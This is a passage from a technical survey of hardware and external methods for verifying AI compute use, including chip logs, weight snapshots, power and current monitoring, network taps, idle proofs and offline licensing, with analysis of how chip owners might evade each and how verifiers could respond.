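A useful log for an accelerator would record at least the mode and time of each start, a hash of the firmware version at each load, a hash of each workload, and, at intervals, a hash of the model weights in memory.

Baker and colleagues describe how the workload entries could be created. When the owner loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software checks the declaration, or signs the logged data so that the verifier can check it later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related scheme from the company EQTY. The hardware keys of the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start and a session key, which signs any code or data loaded later for training. The report suggests sharing these workload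 logs with auditors, who could check them by hand at first.

In the opening case, whether the log shows the three-day gap depends on what writes it. If software in the confidential virtual machine writes the log, Monday's last entry is a shutdown and the next entry is a start on Thursday evening. The chain is intact even though the three days are missing. If the GPU's start-up firmware writes an entry at every start, whatever the mode, the log also contains a start in CC-Off on Monday evening. The verifier then knows about the three days but not what ran during them.

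Recording the work itself requires a logger that the host can't interfere with and that keeps running in CC-Off. One candidate is the enclosed "guarantee processor" from the previous section. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which tampering with the enclosure would wipe the key that signs the processor's claims. Because the processor has its own firmware, it could presumably keep a log whatever mode the AI chip was in.

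According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to monitor their use, and even high-end accelerators such as the H100 lack built-in sealed logging.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

Much of the work on logging inside AI chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part of the weights, called a shard. Shavit proposes that the firmware pause the chip at random moments, copy the shard to the host for the owner to store, and compute a hash of it. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just before each one.

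The hash is either stored in permanent on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signed by the chip and sent to a server that the verifier trusts. If the hash goes to a server, the chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receiving it. On-chip storage suits a site with no outside connection. It needs little space, since a year's hashes take up about 1.2 kilobytes at one snapshot every ten days.

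Later, the verifier asks the owner for the shard that matches a hash and for a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in order and saved copies of the model. A shard has millions or billions of values, so an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one. If the run described in the transcript produces that shard, the verifier learns what the chip was training.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. In each inspection they would confirm the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For a run spread over a year, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections reduces to

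n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (m/C)(1 − e^(−fT))),

where m is the number of chips in the run, C is the number the owner has, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, T is the number of days between rounds of inspection, and p is the chance of catching the run.

In one of his examples, the run needs 9.9×10^24 operations and the owner has 100,000 H100s. At peak speed, 314 of those chips could finish the run in a year. With one snapshot every ten days and inspections every 30 days, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of having logged a snapshot in any one period. Inspecting a random chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance (0.00314 × 0.95) of finding evidence. Inspectors need 771 inspections a year, less than 1% of the fleet, to have a 90% chance of catching the run.

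Assuming peak speed is cautious, because a run on faster chips uses fewer of them and so takes more inspections to detect. At the 4×10^14 operations a second used earlier, the run would occupy about 785 chips, and roughly 310 inspections would be enough. Less frequent snapshots would have a larger effect, raising the number of inspections in Shavit's example to about 2,800 at one snapshot every hundred days.

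A snapshot taken before a run reaches the forbidden size is not evidence of a violation, so Shavit's numbers apply to runs that reach twice that size. The scheme would still need few inspectors at large scale. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

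### Where the sampling can fail

These calculations assume that every chip in the run was logging. If the 314 chips were used for training in CC-Off mode, and the logging firmware did not run in that mode, inspectors could examine every chip and find no trace of the run.

The verifier might still catch the owner from the missing snapshots. Suppose the owner switched all 100,000 chips to CC-Off for three days. At the rate above, a chip averages 0.3 snapshots in three days, and one used honestly has a 74% chance of logging none, so a single empty log wouldn't be suspicious. But the 63 or so chips inspected that month should together have about 19 snapshots from those days if they were all busy. If they had none, the verifier would have good reason to ask why. The same test would usually miss an owner who switched only 314 chips, since most samples of 63 would contain none of them.

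Shavit proposes that the hardware accept only signed firmware and that chip makers sign only versions that keep the log. He points out two ways around this. Makers may already have signed older versions without logging, so the chip has to block a return to them. An owner could put off installing the logging version until just before an inspection, so the chip has to prove at an earlier date that this version is installed. NVIDIA would also have to make logging work in every mode of its GPUs.

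Some chips might not log at all. Data centres also use accelerators for work other than training, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell the two apart. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some of the chips. This is a large exception for a verifier concerned about hidden work, because the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored.

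Progress since 2023 has been mostly theoretical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium, with a timeline of one to five years. It describes the method as probably worth trying on existing chips, though it works best on chips with strong security. In 2026, Ansari still described a "substantial", though narrowing, gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

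Checking the transcripts is also an unsolved problem. Earlier methods re-run short segments of training and check whether each ends near the next saved copy of the model, but researchers have found ways to fool them. Shavit needs a stronger method because the owner in his scheme knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the original run.

### Catching a dropped entry

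An owner who cannot stop a GPU from writing its log can try to hide part of it. Suppose the GPU has logged 100 entries and the last 20 concern an undeclared run.

Sequence numbers would expose a deletion from the middle of the log, because there would be a gap in the numbering. They would not help if the owner handed over only entries 1 to 80 of a longer log and claimed that it ended there. The hash chain would also still be valid, because removing later entries doesn't change the earlier ones.

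The GPU can solve this by signing a count of entries, like the count of certificates in the previous section. An inspector who sees a signed total of 100 would then know that the log had been shortened. If the GPU also signs the latest hash, the owner cannot show two inspectors different logs of the same length. The count and the hash must be stored where the owner cannot restore an old copy.

Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could also keep the certificates themselves in secure storage. The owner then couldn't delete them, though the storage would eventually fill up.

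The verifier can instead collect the latest hash at regular intervals. Once the verifier has a hash, the owner cannot remove or change any entry it covers. If a hash arrives every hour, the owner can tamper only with entries from the past hour. Collecting the hashes in one place that all inspectors can read would also expose an owner who gave them different versions of the log.

None of these measures would detect work done while the logging firmware was not running. Entries 80 and 81 could be three days apart, and the sequence numbers and the count would still be correct. If a GPU had to write an entry every five minutes, even when idle, a three-day gap would show up as 864 missing entries. Such a log would have about 105,000 entries a year, and proving that any one of them was in the log would take only 17 hashes. But a powered-off GPU would leave the same gap, so the gap alone would not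 show whether the GPU had been working.

| Defence | Log cut short | Different logs for different readers | Logging firmware not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Misses it | Exposes it only if readers compare entries | Misses it |
| Signed count and latest hash | Exposes it | Exposes it | Misses it |
| Entries in secure storage | Exposes it until the storage is full | Exposes it if each reader gets a signed copy | Misses it |
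| Latest hash sent every hour | Exposes it, except for the last hour | Exposes it if readers compare hashes | Leaves a silence to explain |
| Acknowledgement required to continue | Exposes it | Exposes it if readers share one server | Prevents it only if the requirement holds in every mode |

Requiring an acknowledgement comes closest to the browser's refusal. In one version, which Baker and colleagues call offline licensing, chips periodically share their certificates and lose some functions if no confirmation comes back in time. If the hardware enforced this in CC-Off as well, the owner could do little unrecorded work. Whoever sends the confirmations could also switch off the owner's chips, which many owners would find hard to accept.

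### Handing over hashes and keeping the contents

A detailed log would reveal the owner's models, data and customers. The owner can avoid this with a commitment, which means giving the verifier a hash of the content now and revealing the content itself later if the verifier asks. The verifier cannot work out the content from the hash, and the owner cannot later substitute different content, because its hash would not match.

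A verifier could identify a short entry from its hash by guessing. An NVIDIA GPU has only three modes in its basic design, so the verifier could hash all three names and see which one matched. To prevent this, the owner can have the GPU add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal the number only when opening that entry. With a Merkle tree, the owner can open one entry from a log of a million and prove that it belongs there with about 640 bytes, while the other entries stay hidden. The number and timing of entries could still reveal how busy the owner was.

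Shavit's proposal would let the verifier check the contents without seeing them. The owner first reports hashes of its training transcripts. Later, it loads the originals into a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster checks that the originals match the hashes, re-runs samples of the training, tests whether the run followed the rules, and releases only the results.

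The owner has to keep the originals until then. Each saved copy of a large model may take terabytes. The owner can't simply retrain the model to replace a lost copy, because small hardware variations make repeated training runs produce different weights, and even a tiny difference changes the hash. An agreement would need a rule for lost files, or an owner could claim to have lost whatever was incriminating. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as an auditor would.

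Commitments made before training are particularly useful. If the chip logs a hash of the settings and training data at the start, the owner cannot later invent a transcript to fit the snapshots, because the hash was fixed before the owner knew what the snapshots would be. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data, because that data doesn't exist at the start.

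## Can evidence from outside the chip account for all its time?

A chip's log contains nothing about the hours when its logging firmware was not running. A power meter on the supply cable and a device that copies network traffic both keep recording during those hours, whatever mode the chip is in. The verifier can own these instruments, so it does not have to rely on the chip's maker or on software that the chip's owner controls. The instruments must be precise, because in a large data centre a whole training run can fit within a small measurement error.

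### Adding up the hours

Compute accounting starts from the most work the chips could have done. The owner's declared work and the idle time the verifier has confirmed must add up to that total, and any shortfall could be a hidden run. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, physically secured chips check that the declared work is accurate, for example by reproducing it, and that it adds up to the total the verifier expects from power meters or other sensors in the data centre.

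Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips. With 8,760 hours in a year, that makes 87.6 million chip-hours. If the owner declares 82 million and the verifier confirms them all, 5.6 million are left. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the rate used earlier, they could hold

5.6 million × 3,600 × (4×10^14) ≈ 8×10^24 operations.

This is slightly less than the benchmark run of 10^25 operations. But an owner whose software reached 5×10^14 operations a second, about half the chip's advertised peak, could finish that run in the same hours. The verifier should therefore assume the highest speed the owner could plausibly reach, or get proof that the chips were idle.

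Undeclared work can also fit within the declared hours. Suppose the verifier overestimates the time the declared jobs need by 10% of the declared total, so that jobs which seem to fill 82 million chip-hours need only 73.8 million. The chips could perform about 1.2×10^25 operations in the other 8.2 million, enough for the benchmark run even if the verifier has confirmed every idle hour.

An owner could create this kind of error by claiming that its software is slow. All large jobs lose time to communication and other delays, and the verifier may not know how much. If the owner says that its declared jobs ran at 35% of the chips' peak when they ran at 40%, the jobs took 10 million fewer chip-hours than it claims. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to estimate the best efficiency that an owner could have achieved with a given workload and cluster.

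The precision the verifier needs depends on the rule and the size of the fleet. The 10^25 threshold is fairly strict. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, mention a US executive order that for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The limits for a rule at that level are ten times the earlier limits for a 10^25 rule.

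| Number of chips | Capacity in a year | Share that can stay unexplained under a 10^25 rule | Share under a 10^26 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3×10^26 operations | 8% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 1.3×10^27 operations | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3×10^28 operations | 0.08% | 0.8% |

These shares have to cover the combined error in the chips' speed, the declared work and the idle time. Random errors matter little, because they mostly cancel out over thousands of chips and a year of readings. An owner with something to hide will look for an error that is always in the same direction, because it won't cancel out.

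### How much hidden work can a power meter rule out?

A verifier could estimate how many operations a chip performed by dividing its energy use by the energy per operation, but the energy per operation varies a great deal. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100. It ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as often as possible. The number format had the largest effect, a factor of 13.5, while the values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of nearly two.

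The owner can exploit this range by running its declared job as cheaply as possible and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. The verifier has to accept any total that an honest run of the declared job could have used, so the most that the owner can hide is

hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] / r_hidden.

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per operation that the declared job could use, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The overhead is the power the chip draws apart from computing, and it also varies.

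Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the verifier could confirm that the declared job used 16-bit numbers, which narrowed its energy per operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. The worst case comes when the declared job takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The saved energy is then enough for 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could do at 16 bits in the whole period. These operations also fit into the time available, because 58% of the time is free and the A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers (0.58 × 2 = 1.16).

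Perhaps no real schedule can reach all these extremes at once, so the researchers also built an attack. Each cheating run did the same declared work as an honest run, but on data that takes less energy to process. It then used the saved energy for 8-bit operations, so both runs used the same total energy. The cheating runs passed the energy check while hiding up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for a verifier who has a power meter and also knows the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

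Further checks and assumptions bring the upper limit down. Each row below keeps those above it.

| What the verifier adds | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power meter and confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work on its own hardware at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Assuming that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
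| Assuming that the chip stays loaded with work and never goes cold | 0.059 |

The re-running step depends on the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for an outside verifier to learn it. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The last two rows are assumptions about what the owner is doing, and a careful owner might act differently. If the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which the researchers think likely for training a frontier model, the limit is 0.66, or 0.23 with re-running.

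At their advertised peak, 10,000 A100s could do about 9.8×10^25 16-bit operations in a year. If the shares for one chip applied to the whole fleet, a limit of 0.059 would allow about 6×10^24 hidden operations, which is few enough for a rule set at 10^25 operations. The demonstrated attack would hide about 4×10^25. With 100,000 chips, even the 0.059 limit would allow nearly six hidden runs of 10^25 operations each.

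Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their result to a fleet, because an owner with many chips could also choose how to spread the work among them. They used the chip's own energy counter as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the supply cable would also measure the energy used by cooling and power conversion, which would widen the limits. On this evidence, total energy is a weak basis for compute accounting unless the verifier can also re-run the declared work and knows how fast the chips were running.

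### Telling training apart by its current

The pattern of a chip's power use over time contains more information than the total. A training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to the model's weights. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip draws less power during it. Inference has no backward pass and no update.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data.

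They then disguised training as inference in four ways: splitting the weight update into chunks, throttling the chip, mixing training with decoy inference, and mixing decoy inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The researchers tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% of the disguised LoRA. Adding a rule that detects the short dip in power during each weight update raised the LoRA detection rate to at least 98%.

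Rahman and Tajdari (2026) had tried the same task with telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and activity that the chip supplies to the host. Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise, but only 42.6% on the hardest, another version of LoRA mixed with inference. Telemetry also passes through the owner's software, which could replay old readings from a legitimate job while a hidden one runs, a problem that an outside probe avoids.

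### Checking the current against the declared work

Both of those classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may fail against a disguise that nobody thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests the opposite approach, in which the verifier records the current while the chip does its declared work and later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different.

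The experiment used one H200 with a current probe on its auxiliary power cable, taking about 200,000 samples a second. The 62 runs lasted 23.4 hours in all and used a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson also recorded openly run training, non-AI work and five ways of hiding training:

- **Time-sharing:** training and inference take turns on the chip.
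- **Co-location:** training runs as a second process in the capacity that inference leaves spare.
- **Jitter:** the owner makes the timing of training steps irregular.
- **Padding:** the owner pads out the training.
- **Power cap:** the owner lowers the chip's power limit.

In this test, the owner controls all the software on the chip but cannot touch the probe. A program learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings, then scores each five-second window by how unusual it is. The alarm threshold is the score exceeded by 5% of windows in a second set of recordings of declared work. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

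The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including every window of co-location, although its recordings contained no training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows. That day also included 188 complete training episodes, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, that alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds of the first training step, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

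One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to estimate a rate from, and only about half an hour of that time was text generation. But if a fleet of 10,000 chips had the same rate, the verifier would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. It would need a stricter rule for alarms or a way to combine them across chips.

The method also depends heavily on accurate recordings of the declared work. Kimpson tested what happens when the recordings are incomplete or when the owner secretly runs training while the verifier is making them.

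| Recordings of declared work | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Detects all 188 episodes | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Idle time missing from both sets | Still flags all co-location | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time only in the set that fixes the threshold | Misses all 188 episodes | No alarms |
| Training makes up 5% of the set that fixes the threshold | Misses the hardest co-location run | Fewer windows flagged |
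| Training makes up 7% of the set that the program learns from | Misses ordinary full training | No increase in flagged windows |

The verifier would notice the constant alarms in the second row. The cases in the last three rows are more dangerous because a monitor that raises no alarms looks the same whether it works or not. In the fourth row, an owner needed only 18 training windows among 340 honest ones, or about 90 seconds in half an hour of recordings.

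Kimpson's remedy is to watch the owner closely during recording, and then run known training on the chip to see whether the monitor reacts. The test has to resemble the hidden work, because the monitor in the fourth row still flagged more than 99% of openly run training while missing the co-located run. The recordings should also cover several days. With recordings from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of text generation from other days.

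An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor reacted just as strongly to undeclared non-AI work, and to training runs that threw away every update. Kimpson did not test an owner who adapts to the detector, more than one chip on a probe, or the LoRA disguise that caused trouble for the classifiers. The results are encouraging for one chip with a short list of declared jobs, but they are much weaker evidence about a cloud provider with thousands of customers.

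### Training seen from the building's power supply

Installing a probe on every chip is a large job, so a verifier would prefer to use one meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked in power draw for the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second. Their algorithm, which follows this rhythm as it drifts, detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two meter readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

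Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only one of eight disguises that hid much from the algorithm. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a day of observation still exposed 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The disguise did not slow the chips, but it made the model learn less from each step, so in tests with a small model the owner needed 93% to 267% more computation to get the same result.

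All the power data came from a simulation, and no one has tried the method on a real data centre. The simulated training run used 90% of the building's power in most tests and 20% in the smallest. In the earlier example, the 800 of 10,000 chips that the owner set aside for a year would use about 8%, so the method could miss them. It could also mistake other work with a regular cycle for training.

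### Does the current reveal the chip's mode?

None of these studies compares confidential mode with CC-Off or developer-tools mode, so there is no evidence yet that a verifier can distinguish them from power or current readings. This is not a serious weakness for Kimpson's check, because a verifier who can detect undeclared work directly has less need to know the mode. The check should also apply to undeclared software inside a confidential virtual machine, which the GPU's own report does not cover.

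Confidential mode slows inference, so the same declared job might produce a different pattern of current in each mode. A verifier should therefore make its recordings in the mode that the owner has promised to use. If the patterns do differ, switching modes would set off an alarm even when the job stayed the same, so the current might also be a useful check on the mode.

### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

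Another kind of outside evidence comes from the data that enters and leaves the servers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that totals such as the number of operations reveal little about whether an owner followed rules on which models it may run and for what purpose. He proposes evidence detailed enough to identify each pass of data through a model.

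His design groups AI servers inside a perimeter and puts a network tap on every link that crosses it. The tap copies the traffic, hashes it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner keeps the traffic, or a means of recreating it, and a list of the jobs that each part belongs to. An audit then goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
2. The owner supplies the matching traffic, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
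3. Computers in an isolated room at the data centre check the traffic against the hashes. There are at least three of these computers or small clusters, which the owner, the verifier and a third party each trust separately.
4. They repeat the computation and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. If they agree with one another, they release a short verdict.

Checking a random sample of the records takes much less computation than repeating everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 3,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false.

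The number of checks depends on the precision the verifier wants, not on the number of records. If each record represents the same amount of computation, the verifier needs 37 checks a year for 10,000 chips, about 380 for 100,000 and about 3,800 for a million to be 95% sure of catching an owner that hides a 10^25-operation run behind false records. These checks are far more precise than a power meter.

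However, the calculation covers only work that has a record. A hidden job that sent nothing across the perimeter would leave no traffic to sample. The owner would normally need to bring in training data and take out the finished model, but it could disguise both as part of declared jobs. A check that sampled the disguised traffic should fail. Cankaya would also compare the work that the traffic explains with the servers' capacity, which is again compute accounting.

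Training is harder to monitor in this way than inference. For inference, the perimeter can enclose a few hundred accelerators, and the heavy traffic among them stays inside. A training run may spread across a whole cluster, so either the perimeter must enclose the cluster or the taps must handle the much faster links between chips. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

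The system's parts have already been used in practice. Cankaya cites the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has tested the complete system against a hostile owner, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to criticise.

### Showing that a chip is idle

Power readings and traffic records both leave the idle hours open to dispute. The 2025 papers on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees propose settling them with the guarantee processor described earlier. It could certify that the AI chip was idle or offline by signing a statement that no instructions arrived between two given times. Certificates for all 5.6 million spare chip-hours in the earlier sum would account for them. However, existing servers have no such processor, and the strongest designs need new hardware around the chip.

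A memory-filling test could work on chips that already exist. The verifier sends random data until the chip's memory, the host's memory and any disks are full. It then asks for pieces chosen at random and requires fast answers. Random data cannot be compressed, so an owner who wants space for a model has to delete some of it. If the owner deletes 10%, each request has a 10% chance of asking for a deleted piece. The chance that 100 requests all ask for pieces the owner still has is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

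The deadline has to be very short, because the owner could keep the missing data on another server and fetch it on request. Cankaya estimates that reading local memory takes around 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes one or two microseconds. A well-placed instrument should detect the difference, but he knows of nobody who has shown this in practice. The alternative is to unplug the server from the network during the test.

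Cankaya expects filling the chip and host memory of a group of servers to take tens of minutes, and filling the disks to take hours. These are estimates, and Amodo Design has only done early experiments. If the estimates are right, the test suits servers that will be idle for days, but not servers on short breaks between jobs. The 5.6 million spare chip-hours come to 560 hours per chip. The verifier could cover most of them if each chip were idle for a few weeks at a time, but almost none if the idle time came in ten-minute breaks.

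The random data also has to stay in place for the whole idle period. If the verifier in the opening case filled the servers' memory on Friday, it would learn nothing about the three days before. Filling the memory would still erase any model stored there, so an owner who wanted to keep a hidden model would have to send it out through the network taps first.

### Installation, secrets and exact repetition

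The main advantage of outside evidence is that the verifier does not have to trust complicated chips. Cankaya points out that researchers have built malicious changes into a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. His design still uses chips, but each side trusts only its own and checks the other side's output. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light.

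Collecting evidence from outside the chip requires a great deal of physical security. Gargiulo and Kulp accept that a current probe requires access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site. But they argue that an owner can forge telemetry in software, while fooling a probe requires changing how the work runs, which slows it down. Cankaya's system also needs guards, inspections, and shielding or jamming against hidden radio signals. His target, which is not an estimate, is for the system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

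Owners will also worry about their secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals, so a probe that can identify training might also reveal other information. A slower probe may reduce the risk, and their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256. For network taps, Cankaya proposes sending out only hashes and giving the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives to check. Still, a malicious device in the audit room could leak one bit each time it failed on purpose, so both sides would have to agree on a limit for failures.

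Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because AI chips often give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. If the audit tolerates small differences, an owner could hide data in them. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the owner avoids operations whose order depends on chance timing, and records the type of chip, the model's weights, the software, how the work was divided and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during inference. He has demonstrated this in software on a model with 4 billion parameters, but not yet efficiently. The demonstration also leaves open whether an auditor could repeat parts of a frontier training run at a reasonable cost.

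### Work on machines that nobody monitors

These methods only cover chips that the verifier knows about. The better they work, the more reason an owner has to do forbidden work on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Compute accounting would then balance at every monitored site without revealing that work.

Power use is a poor guide to such places. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that load but could not tell from the load alone that it came from AI chips. The owner could also generate its own power. Monitoring the site's outside connections would not help much either, because the traffic that would reveal a training run stays on the internal network. The survey suggests combining power data with satellite and aerial images, since a building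 that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

Baker and colleagues also propose relying on people, through protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Any of these could reveal a hidden data centre as well as a false declaration. They need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the hidden work and how loyal those people are to the owner.

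## Could the unmeasured modes be removed?

After an owner has used an unmeasured mode, counters, logs and power meters help a verifier find out what happened. Another approach is to build a chip that will not compute unless it is in a measured state. In the opening case, the owner could still have switched off confidential mode on Monday evening, but its GPUs would have done no work until it switched the mode back on.

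### Hiding work and recording it

Confidential mode hides a GPU's work from the host and comes with a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings. If a rule required this mode, owners could no longer train in CC-Off, but the verifier still wouldn't know what their GPUs were running. The owner in an earlier example would be obeying the rule because it kept its GPUs in confidential mode all year, even though it trained an undeclared model in a second virtual machine.

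A rule could instead require measurement, so that a chip computes only while trusted firmware records what it runs. This would give the verifier evidence about the work itself, and owners could choose whether to hide that work from the host.

In principle, measurement does not need encryption. A TPM measures software on ordinary servers with unencrypted memory, and signing the results requires only a protected key. But the recording firmware does need protection from interference, because in CC-Off, administrators on the host might alter a program after the firmware hashed it, or alter the record. A firewall could block them from writing to the recorder and the measured programs while still letting them read everything else.

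The nearest commercial product is Fleet Intelligence, a free NVIDIA service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. According to NVIDIA, a program on the host collects readings such as power, temperature and errors. Once a day, or on demand, the service also gets signed measurements from each GPU and compares them with reference values. This attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper. The newer GPUs may be able to attest outside confidential mode, since NVIDIA offers the service to data-centre owners in general and many of them presumably don't use that mode. NVIDIA doesn't say whether it has to be on. The check covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the programs it ran.

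### Making the mode permanent

The GPU currently reads its mode at each reset from a setting that the owner can change. NVIDIA could write and sign firmware that ignores this setting and always starts the GPU in a measured state. The GPU would check the signature at start-up, then burn a fuse to raise the minimum version it accepts, so that the owner could not go back to older firmware. The verifier would confirm the version from an attestation report.

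A fuse could also store the mode itself. The manufacturer would burn it at the factory, or the owner would burn it in front of an inspector. The chip's circuits would then keep the compute units off in any other mode. This is safest if the circuits read the fuse directly, because later firmware could ignore a fuse that only firmware reads.

A permanent mode would make each report much more informative. Today's reports show the mode only as far back as the last reset. If a report also showed the burnt fuse, the verifier would know that the GPU could not compute outside the measured mode from then on, provided nobody had broken its keys or packaging. People with physical access to phones, game consoles and other locked-down devices have repeatedly bypassed firmware restrictions, so the verifier would still need to inspect some chips.

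NVIDIA holds the key that signs its GPUs' firmware. A mode made permanent in firmware would last only until NVIDIA signed a version that restored the old modes, perhaps because a government ordered it to. The GPU could require a second signature from an outside body, but every urgent security fix would then have to wait for both signatures. A burnt fuse that the circuits read directly would not depend on signed firmware, but the owner could never undo it, even to sell the chip to a buyer who wanted the other modes.

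### Permits that run out

Offline licensing makes a chip slow down or stop unless the owner regularly renews a signed permit. It is "offline" because the chip needs no network connection, and the owner can bring the permit on a storage device. Petrie's design, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, is one version. From the parts that Ansari describes, it would work roughly as follows:

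1. The manufacturer builds the licensor's public key into the chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. The chip generates a random nonce, and the owner sends it to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs a permit that contains the nonce and an allowance of work.
4. Each security block checks the signature. The nonce prevents the owner from using an old permit again.
5. The allowance runs down as the chip computes.
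6. When it reaches zero, the blocks cut off circuits that the chip needs in order to work.

Ansari also describes a cheaper version, in which a permit sets maximum values for the H100's existing performance counters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes offline licensing as part of a "pause button" for large training runs. They compare such advance controls to withholding tax from wages, and seizing chips or fining a data centre after a violation to collecting unpaid tax.

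If the licensor stops renewing permits, the owner can still use up the ones it has, so each permit must be too short for the whole fleet to finish a forbidden run. The table shows the limits for the 10^25-operation run used earlier, at the same speed per chip.

| Number of chips | Permits must be shorter than | Minimum renewals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 350 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 35,000 |
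| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3.5 million |

The owner must also be unable to stockpile permits. If a chip slows down rather than stops when its permit expires, the slowdown has to be large. At a tenth of their normal speed, 100,000 chips would still finish the run in 29 days.

Whoever holds the licensing key can effectively stop the owner's chips by refusing to renew their licenses. The holder could be the manufacturer, a government or an international body, or the chip could require signatures from several of them. The public key in the chip cannot change, so if someone stole the matching private key, the licensor could not switch existing chips to a new key. Building several public keys into each chip would reduce this risk.

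A basic permit limits how much work a chip does but not what kind. An owner with valid permits could run an undeclared job in CC-Off and keep renewing the permits.

### Permits in exchange for records

The verifier can close this loophole by renewing permits only for owners who hand over complete records. The exchange could work like this:

1. The chip's firmware logs each session and job, and signs the latest hash and a count of the entries.
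2. At the end of the period, the owner sends the log to the verifier.
3. The verifier checks that the count matches, that the chip was in a measured state throughout, and that the hours add up.
4. If everything is in order, the verifier signs a permit that contains the latest hash.
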